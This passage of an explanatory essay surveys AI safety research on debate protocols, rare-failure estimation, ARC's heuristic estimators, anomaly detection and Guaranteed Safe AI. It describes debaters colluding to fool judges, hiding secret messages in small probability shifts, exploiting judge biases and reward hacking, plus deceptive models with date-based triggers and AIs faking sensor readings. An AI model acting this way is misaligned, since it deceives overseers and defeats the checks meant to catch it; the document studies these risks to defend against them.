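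Alice bears the larger burden. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short for an AI may become far too long to produce once every step has to make sense to a person. A programmer in Alice's position would have to document why each line of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies related protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to the judge without an opponent.

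### Prover–estimator debate

To avoid writing everything out, debaters must again split a claim into parts and examine only some of them, which brings back the problem of obfuscation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the honest opponent's task. Bob, now the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true, instead of finding the false one. Alice, the prover, must then show that his probabilities are wrong.

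The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes". A trusted random draw then picks an answer with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's last probability was too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
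4. A second random draw uses these probabilities to mark each subclaim true or false, and the rules work out what this implies for the claim that Alice split. If the result differs from Bob's last probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the debate returns to step 2.
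6. After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses the difference between this judgement and Bob's probability in the same way.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. The stakes grow by a factor ρ each round, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

Now suppose Alice claims that the dangerous solvent is safe. She splits the claim into ten parts, then splits one of those into ten, and so on for three rounds, which gives a thousand possible final steps. One of them is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He says that exactly one of the first ten subclaims is false, and that each is equally likely to be that one. Each subclaim then has a probability of 0.9, but together they still imply that the main claim is false, so Alice can't catch him in an inconsistency.

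After the next two rounds, Bob's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.999. A person then judges the final step. If Alice said that 0.999 is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she had said that 0.999 is too high. She also missed the reward in step 1, because Bob's probability of 0 never produced the answer "yes". Telling the truth would have earned her that reward every time.

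Alice could beat these probabilities if she knew where the flaw was, since she could always steer the debate towards true subclaims. Bob can defend himself by consulting a copy of Alice's program. If it can identify which subclaims are true, he can use it to improve his estimates. His probabilities only need to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth.

### Stable and unstable arguments

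An honest Alice faces the opposite danger. Suppose the solvent is safe and all thousand steps are true, but Bob lies and gives the same probabilities as before. His answers are consistent, so Alice can expose only the tiny error in the last round, where he says 0.999 instead of 1.

To protect her, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that her argument is stable. Suppose random answers replace the true answers to the subclaims, and each is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε. When ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims can cause only a small doubt about the conclusion.

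Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. Suppose 400 of 600 studies favor the drug, and the claim is that most do. The claim fails only if at least 100 of the 400 are wrong. If someone picks the 100 wrong studies at random, each favorable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the claim always fails. No other way of choosing errors makes the claim more likely to fail for the same ε, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

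A mathematical proof is much more fragile, because one false step ruins it. If a proof has ten steps, someone can pick one at random and make it false. Each step then has only a 1/10 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ has to be 10. A proof that splits directly into a thousand steps needs ρ = 1,000.

The solvent argument is also a chain in which every part must hold, with ten parts in each round. The value of ρ that its designers choose determines whether Bob's lie pays:

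| Designers' choice | Alice's average payoff if Bob is honest | Alice's average payoff if Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 4 | 0.0039 | 0.001 |
| ρ = 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

With ρ = 4, lying cuts Bob's loss to Alice by almost three quarters. With ρ = 10, he loses ten times as much by lying as by being honest. But the larger value slows training because it shrinks the reward for an honest answer. Trainers need roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. That is 64 debates for ρ = 4 but 1,000 for ρ = 10, which is no better than checking steps at random.

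The definition of stability had to be revised. An early version of the paper measured changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to the others, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected it. The current definition, in a version from July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim alone. The two probabilities can differ greatly. In Bob's lie, each of the ten subclaims has a probability of 0.9, but if nine are true, the tenth is certainly false.

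### What the new theorem guarantees

The theorem has a part for each side. The part for an honest Alice requires that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is ρ-stable. If each condition holds on all but a fraction γ of questions, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but a fraction 2γ of them, however much computing power Bob has.

The other part protects an honest Bob and doesn't require stability. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

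P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that the designers choose. A dishonest Alice can therefore split a claim in the most misleading way available and still not profit from it, apart from η. If no stable argument exists, the rules reject true answers along with false ones. This makes debate less useful, and less competitive, but it doesn't reward lies.

Bob's effort grows in proportion to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question and each unit of effort can include one consultation with Alice. The factor 2^(3q) is only 64 when Alice splits a claim into two subclaims, but about a billion when she splits it into ten. In the solvent example with ρ = 4, η must be below 1/256 to be smaller than the reward for honesty, and the formula exceeds 6 × 10¹⁵ before multiplying by n. "Comparable effort" therefore describes how Bob's effort grows, and the actual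 amount could be prohibitive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model the end of training as an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds a nearly optimal response. Under the theorem's conditions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every such equilibrium. For ε = 1%, this is more than 95%. But with ρ = 4 and three rounds, the conditions then allow Alice's ability to answer the subclaims to fail on at most one question in 25,600, and the same limit applies to stability.

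The theorem allows a different Bob for each Alice, so trainers would have to keep improving Bob as Alice changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice. Their proof shows that a small enough program for Bob exists, but training would still have to find one. The procedure that builds Bob in the proof is impractical because it needs the true answers, which would take exponential computing time to obtain.

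### The surviving stories

| Story | Why the theorem leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Judges share a misconception, and both debaters learn to exploit it | The theorem treats human judgement as the truth |
| Bob never learns to give good estimates, and Alice's misleading arguments keep winning | The theorem describes an equilibrium that training may not reach |
| Alice recognises from experience that the solvent is dangerous but can't explain why in steps, so training never rewards the warning | Alice must be able to answer every subclaim |
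| Alice is right about 95 solvents and wrong about the one that gives off a deadly gas | The guarantee is about average accuracy |
| Alice and Bob cooperate to fool the judge | Each debater must try to win |
| Alice gives correct answers but uses her arguments to pass on a secret | The theorem concerns only the answer |

Barnes and Christiano considered the third story a serious limit on debate. Experts often trust a judgement because they have seen many similar cases, and they may be unable to turn that experience into an argument a layperson can check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) combines the theory with experimental evidence. Experiments in 2026 tested the first two stories.

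### Judges who make systematic mistakes

Random mistakes by judges tend to cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones don't, and a debater trained to win will learn to cause them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of causing systematic mistakes. They used AI to help write 68 debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In 64 of them, one side used technical-sounding jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

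These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers gave the tricks to each side equally often, regardless of which side was right. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average trick may be weaker. However, training would similarly select for effective tricks.

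Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, the change in accuracy was not statistically significant (51.3% to 48.8%).

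This comparison may overstate the benefit of debate, because the single AI had to defend the false answer in half the cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that such a rule can make the alternative to debate artificially weak. The improvement over people's initial beliefs doesn't depend on that comparison. Still, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, whereas the theorem assumes the final judgement is always right.

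Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others, who found that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among these judges did not improve accuracy further. Among AI judges, discussion raised accuracy in diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels made up of copies of one model, lone dissenters abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

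Weaker AI judges often gained nothing from the debates. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* likewise found that debate improved on a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This matters because developers are likely to use AI judges, as they can't afford human judgements for millions of training examples.

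### Training that stops short of equilibrium

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in a prover–estimator game on questions about long texts. They updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, roughly as the theory recommends. Neither learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate, her subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob's estimates were close to 50%.

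Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their evidence is limited because they used small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and shallow debates. The largest run took four days to complete 120 iterations. The models struggled even to split a claim sensibly, so the experiment could not test obfuscation. It does show that the right payoffs are not enough to produce the intended behaviour.

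A simpler form of debate has worked better with stronger models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether her final answer was right. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results. They compared debate with training Alice alone against the same judge:

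| Training method | Alice's best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| AI judge and debate | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. It also kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Without an opponent, Alice learned to fool the judge, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because on tasks without known answers, trainers couldn't tell when to stop training.

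Bob also learned to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary of the same study describes critiques in bold type and capital letters that insisted Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. Their version of debate has no recursive splitting or probability estimates, so it tests the general idea but not the 2025 theorem.

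### Cooperation and hidden messages

Even a perfect judge and successful training would not rule out two of the stories. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try their hardest to win. AIs that are already misaligned could agree to fool the judge. The researchers therefore want to start debate training early, with models that don't yet collude, and to keep rewarding each for exposing the other. *AI safety via debate* raised a related worry in 2018, that the training process could be unsafe even if the equilibrium it leads to is aligned.

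A debater can send a hidden message even while giving the right answer. Holland and colleagues studied a debater who wins honestly but also wants to reveal something unrelated to the question. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge ignores errors in Alice's probabilities below a certain size (1/600 when K = 1), so Alice can shift her probabilities slightly up or down, depending on the secret, and still win. A shift a tenth as large leaks about a hundredth as much information per round, but the total leaked grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest that Bob should also look for small errors that persist over many rounds. This limits the leak they studied but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't guarantee that a debate carries no other message.

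## Rare failures hidden in a network: estimates that fall between story and proof

The theorem about debate limits how often answers are wrong on average, so it leaves room for a system that is almost always right and disastrous once in a billion times. The failure story for this case runs as follows:

1. Engineers train a network to control cleaning robots and test it in a million simulated shifts without seeing a failure.
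2. The network has also learned to pour solvent over the wiring when its camera shows a certain pattern of light, which happens in about one shift in a billion.
3. The company installs the network in robots all over the world.
4. The pattern turns up in a hospital, and the robot starts a fire.

A trigger that is rare in testing can also become common later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests that never mention that date will miss the problem, and every copy of the model will fail on the same day when the year arrives.

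### What testing can establish

If the robot fails in one shift in a billion, a million tests have a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Engineers need about 3 billion tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 100 billion to estimate the failure rate to within 10%. At one test a second on one machine, 3 billion tests take 95 years. But a million robots working one shift a night would produce about one failure every three years.

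*Low probability estimation in language models* defines the problem for a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a check C that returns 1 for a catastrophic output. The task is to estimate

Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D,

even when this probability is too small for sampling to detect.

A good estimate of how often a rare failure occurs would also help engineers remove it. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple plan. Engineers build a catastrophe detector, search for the kinds of input that set it off most often, and train the model to set it off less. If they estimate the rate by sampling and the sample contains no catastrophes, the estimate is zero and training has nothing to correct.

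### Compact proofs

A trained network is a fixed list of arithmetic operations, so in principle someone can prove how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each was trained to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof runs each network on all of them and shows that the networks are right 99.92% of the time on average.

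That approach is hopeless for a large network, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. They first worked out how the networks do the task. A transformer gives each number in its input a weight, called attention. In these networks, increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The network then copies the number with the most attention.

This explanation reduces the number of cases to check. Attention takes a weighted average of the numbers, and an average can't be worse than the worst thing in it. So to show that the network handles 5, 20, 60, 31 correctly, we only need to check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 5, 5, 60, 31 and 20, 20, 60, 31. Every sequence that needs checking has at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs split the network into parts and assume the worst case for each part separately.

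| Proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Bound the parts separately, with a correction | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Bound the parts separately, without the correction | 34.9% | 2 million |

The correction in the third row addresses a worst case that cannot occur. Two parts of the network may depend on the same input number, and a naive proof allows that number to be, say, 3 when bounding one part and 50 when bounding the other. Gross and colleagues removed most of this inconsistency by using their knowledge of which parts barely change with which numbers. This doubled the accuracy the proof established without making the proof longer.

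Across 102 ways of building a proof, shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, and they required a more detailed explanation of the network. For proofs of similar length, the bound was stronger when the explanation was closer to what the network computes.

Compounding small errors are the main obstacle to using this method on larger networks. If a proof simplifies ten stages of a network and can show only that each simplification changes the result by at most 10%, the worst-case errors multiply to 1.1¹⁰, a change of about 160%. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, leaving an error of around 30%, but a proof can't assume this without justification. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices in this way, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound uninformative.

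Even the 95.3% bound is far too weak to rule out the failure in the robot story. The network could still fail on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and any one of those could be a dangerous trigger.

Later work has mostly used compact proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025) as papers that use the method, and recommends it because it measures both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. Gross and colleagues suggested a different direction, replacing worst-case assumptions about errors with reasonable guesses. ARC, which funded their project, had already begun studying how to make such guesses systematically.

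### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe statements they can't prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, trace many of these reasons to one rule. If you can estimate the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, you can assume they are independent and multiply the two probabilities to estimate the probability of both. You drop that assumption when someone points out a connection.

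The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x up to one million predicts about 6,250 pairs.

The two events are in fact related, and the estimate can take this into account:

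- If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The estimate rises to 12,500.
- If x isn't divisible by 3, then x + 2 is more likely than usual to be. The estimate falls to about 9,400.
- Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring it to about 8,250.

The true number is 8,169, so the final estimate is within 1%. The first correction made the estimate worse because it included only some of the relevant information. Christiano and colleagues expect that corrections will sometimes do this in any method of this kind, however good.

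The same reasoning can fail completely. Applied to pairs of primes that differ by 1, it again predicts about 6,250 pairs below a million and infinitely many in total. There is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Until someone notices this, the argument assigns probability 1 to a false conclusion. Its probabilities account for bad luck but not for the chance that someone has overlooked a connection.

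Christiano and colleagues want to turn this practice into an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would always give a best guess and revise it as people supplied arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. They list six properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate for X + Y should equal the sum of its estimates for X and Y, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

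### The no-coincidence principle

An estimator that can be wrong is useful only if someone can find out why. ARC addresses this with the no-coincidence principle, which holds that when something happens despite being wildly unlikely under a good heuristic argument, there must be a structural reason. Suppose someone wires up a reversible circuit at random and finds that it returns every input unchanged. A circuit with ten wires has 1,024 possible inputs, and only one of the roughly 10^2,640 ways to rearrange them leaves them all in place. The circuit therefore almost certainly contains a pattern, such as a second half that undoes the first.

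ARC can't state this mathematical conjecture precisely without a formal language for explanations. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, gives a possible exception in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). The Hadamard conjecture is that, for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which every two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it. They had to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone had missed a simple reason for it.

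### Prime factors and the meaning of "mechanistic"

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles sampled behaviour. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one of its researchers, illustrates the idea with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it scores −1. The problem is to estimate the average score.

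Suppose we pick 1,000 of these numbers at random, factor them, and find that 520 have a score of +1 and 480 have a score of −1. The scores add up to 40.

- **Sample average**: 40/1,000 = 0.04. This assumes that the other billion numbers resemble the thousand.
- **Mechanistic estimate**: 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This assumes that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that one number's score tells us nothing about another's. The 1,000 known scores count as themselves, and every other number counts as 0.

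An estimate from a thousand samples is typically off by about 0.03. If the scores cancel like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic estimate of zero is about a thousand times more accurate. The mechanistic estimate also used random numbers, which ARC allows for choosing what to examine.

When ARC published the example, nobody had proved that the scores behave as if they were independent, though this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the +1s and −1s cancel almost as well as coin tosses over long ranges. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof takes 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The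 heuristic argument takes two sentences. ARC is betting that for neural networks, too, a good estimate will take far less work than a proof.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle turns this bet into a target. Neyman and colleagues state it roughly as follows. For every type of network there is an estimator such that, for every setting of the network's weights, there is an explanation of the network that lets the estimator meet three conditions at any level of accuracy:

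1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the corresponding number of random samples through the network.
2. Its average squared error is no larger than the error from those samples.
3. It is mechanistic.

The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and no person needs to understand it. To keep an explanation from simply containing the answer, the principle requires the estimator to do well on average across many random questions about the same network.

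The order of the quantifiers matters here too. One estimator must work for every network, but each network can have its own explanation. An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so a second version of the principle requires an algorithm that tracks the network's training and builds the explanation in about the time training takes. This might double the cost of training. Neyman and colleagues consider that a small price for avoiding catastrophe, but developers who face competitors might disagree.

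An estimator that only matches sampling would not solve the robot's problem. If the failure rate is one in a billion, an estimate from a million samples has a typical error of about 3 in 100 million, roughly thirty times the rate itself. ARC needs an estimator that does much better than sampling on such failures. It expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure.

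In an example from Neyman and colleagues, the catastrophe detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability that all three are met is 10⁻¹⁸. Engineers can estimate the three separate probabilities with about 3 million samples, whereas seeing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

### Cumulant propagation

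ARC's most developed estimator works on multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks in which each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a fixed function to each sum. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

Finding the average output of one neuron doesn't require sampling. Suppose two independent inputs each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and applies ReLU. The weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation σ is 5. The average after ReLU is then σ/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

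Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve and are correlated with each other. Cumulant propagation keeps track of this with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve. The algorithm does the following:

1. Start with the cumulants of the network's inputs.
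2. Calculate how each set of weighted sums changes them.
3. Approximate how the fixed function changes them, ignoring most cumulants above a chosen order K.
4. Repeat for each layer, and report the average of the final output.

Leaving out the higher-order terms is a form of the presumption of independence. It assumes there are no complicated relationships among many neurons except those found in the calculation.

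Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that an algorithm can estimate a network's expected output faster than sampling when the weights are random. For networks of a fixed depth with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorem requires wide layers, a small target error and a polynomial activation function. The error is an average over random choices of the weights, so the error for a particular network could be much larger.

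In experiments with ReLU networks that had 256 neurons per layer, the estimator's advantage over sampling depended on depth. With two hidden layers, sampling needed about 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same error, and with four it needed 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the estimator started to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other steps, so the advantage in seconds is less certain.

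The experiment closest to the robot's story replaced the last function with one that outputs 1 only when its input exceeds 3, so the average output is a small probability. Wu and colleagues gave their estimator about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any probability below one in 5,695. The estimator had a typical error below 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were close to one in 57 million.

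### How an estimate can be wrong

With sampling, we assume that unseen inputs resemble the tested ones, and with a proof, we have to allow for the worst case we haven't ruled out. With a mechanistic estimate, we assume that things are unrelated until we find a connection. This makes the estimate easier to produce than a proof, but a missed connection can make it badly wrong.

Suppose the robot causes a fire only if three safety checks fail together, and each fails once in a million shifts. An estimator that treats the failures as independent gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ per shift. If all three fail for the same reason, such as a clock that reads 2032, the true figure is one in a million, a trillion times higher. An engineer could inspect the assumption about the seal on the robot's sensor in advance, but this estimate comes with no such assumption to inspect, because nobody has listed the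 connection between the failures.

ARC doesn't rule out such errors, but it hopes that each one has a structural reason, that watching the network's training will reveal the reason, and that adding it to the explanation will correct the estimate. Failure stories then have a new use, because a critic's explanation of why the three checks would fail together can be added to the estimator to change its estimate.

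In the full plan set out in the 2026 account, engineers would monitor training, record each new structure as it forms, use the record to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the network until the estimate is acceptably low. This last step demands more of the estimator, because training can lower the estimate either by making the network safer or by finding a network whose risk the estimator underestimates. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate even when something is searching for its mistakes, but it doesn't have one yet.

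### From random weights to trained ones

The theorem covers only networks without structure, and training creates structure. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used their estimator to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has found even tiny trained networks hard to explain. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, which ARC offers as difficult test cases. In earlier experiments on language models with one to four layers, a method based on ARC's ideas estimated the probability of rare outputs by extrapolating from the models' internal values. It did worse than a method that searched directly for inputs that produce those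 outputs.

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center invites the public to improve the estimators for random networks and offers at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

Nobody yet knows what form the explanation of a trained network should take. ARC's best guess is some kind of compression. The program AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a list of random numbers describe it completely. That description is short, but using it means repeating the whole training. The 2026 account suggests a series of descriptions, each longer but faster to run than the last.

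Cryptography gives a reason to monitor training instead of examining the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals only which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a network's weights could hide a dangerous rule in this way, no efficient method could find it afterwards. A record made during training might still contain the rule from before it was hidden. But a company that starts from an older network trained without such a record might have to train a new one from scratch.

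Real data is harder to describe than Wu and colleagues' inputs, which follow a known bell curve. Nobody can deduce from first principles, for example, how many people will ask a chatbot for homework help. ARC accepts using samples to estimate this. Training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, but the data wasn't shaped that way unless someone poisoned it. Engineers could therefore sample the inputs and reserve mechanistic methods for the network. ARC has done little concrete work on this so far.

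### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A good estimate of how often the catastrophe detector goes off is no help if the AI can fool the detector. This is the problem of the diamond in the vault, where ARC's research on the subject began. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed solution:

1. Explain why the detector normally reports that all is well. In the vault, the camera shows a diamond because there is one on the pedestal.
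2. For each new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for the result.
3. If the camera shows a diamond for some other reason, such as a screen in front of the lens, raise an alarm.

Neyman and colleagues would then train the model to avoid both catastrophes and alarms. The method wouldn't need a list of possible tricks, because any unusual reason for a good result would trigger an alarm.

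The idea is easy to state in English, but according to the 2026 account, nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture or produced serious evidence for it. Its author can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. One obvious difficulty is telling a suspicious reason from a new but harmless one. If the company replaces the vault's camera, the picture of the diamond has a new cause, even though nobody has stolen the diamond. ARC has largely set the idea aside while it studies why networks perform well.

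### David Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi left ARC because he no longer believed in the plan. He gave the full version about a 0% chance of success, while he thought his colleagues gave it 10–20%.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, and nothing in its weights explains why he did. An estimator has to treat this as a brute fact. But if it also treats "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it will miss the deception that ARC wants to find. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts should be treated this way.

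Explaining too much is also a danger. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has never connected the two. A search for the best explanation might use its whole budget working out that gravity explains both, and never reach the part of the network that plans a deception. Some explanations also have to mention goals, as when we expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. A similar explanation, "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond", is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the picture.

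A researcher who had returned to ARC answered in the comments in 2026 that ARC now intends to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, such as how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about the outside data can be brute facts, and the estimator should favor simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer divides a budget among explanations, because a single explanation, about as large as the network, has to serve for typical questions about it. The researcher accepted one limit Matolcsi had raised, that if an AI builds another AI to do its work, ARC's method doesn't guarantee that the second one is safe.

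The reply is clearer about where to draw the line, but only by making the task much larger. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond. The 2026 theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns random networks and his objections concern trained ones. The Alignment Research Center says its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case in which they find a structure and use it to correct an estimate, and that continued failure to produce one would be "a huge red flag".

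## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs that depend on a model of the world

ARC wants to work out from a network's weights how often it will cause a catastrophe. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI want to describe the part of the world that an AI can affect and prove that the AI's actions do no harm there, without explaining the network itself. Such a proof would be about events such as fires, power cuts and infections, whereas the theorems so far were mostly about rewards, predictions and answers.

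Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, introduced the term for a family of methods with three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, in a form that others can check.

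The strongest result is a proof that the AI never violates the specification, but a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later helped engineers bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### A storeroom with a temperature limit

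Suppose the cleaning company keeps its solvent in a heated storeroom. Every minute, an AI switches the heater on or off, heating the room when electricity is cheap. Nobody understands how the AI makes its choices.

The world model has three lines:

- With the heater on, the room warms by 0.2 to 0.4 °C a minute.
- With the heater off, it cools by 0.1 to 0.3 °C a minute.
- The thermometer is within 0.5 °C of the true temperature.

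The specification is that the room always stays between 15 and 25 °C.

The verifier checks each choice before it takes effect. It allows "on" only if the thermometer reads 24.1 °C or less, and "off" only if it reads 15.8 °C or more. If the AI proposes a forbidden setting, the verifier substitutes the other one. At a reading of 24.1 °C, the true temperature is at most 24.6 °C, and a minute of heating adds at most 0.4 °C, so the room reaches at most 25 °C. At a reading of 15.8 °C, the true temperature is at least 15.3 °C, and a minute of cooling removes at most 0.3 °C, so the room falls no lower than 15 °C. A room that starts within the limits therefore stays within them, whatever the AI proposes.

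Now suppose the thermometer sticks at 18 °C. The verifier allows both settings, and the AI leaves the heater on because electricity is cheap. The room passes 25 °C between 18 and 36 minutes later. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a storeroom with a working thermometer. The specification also doesn't rule out some other failures, such as a bottle leaking at 20 °C.

### A set of models instead of one

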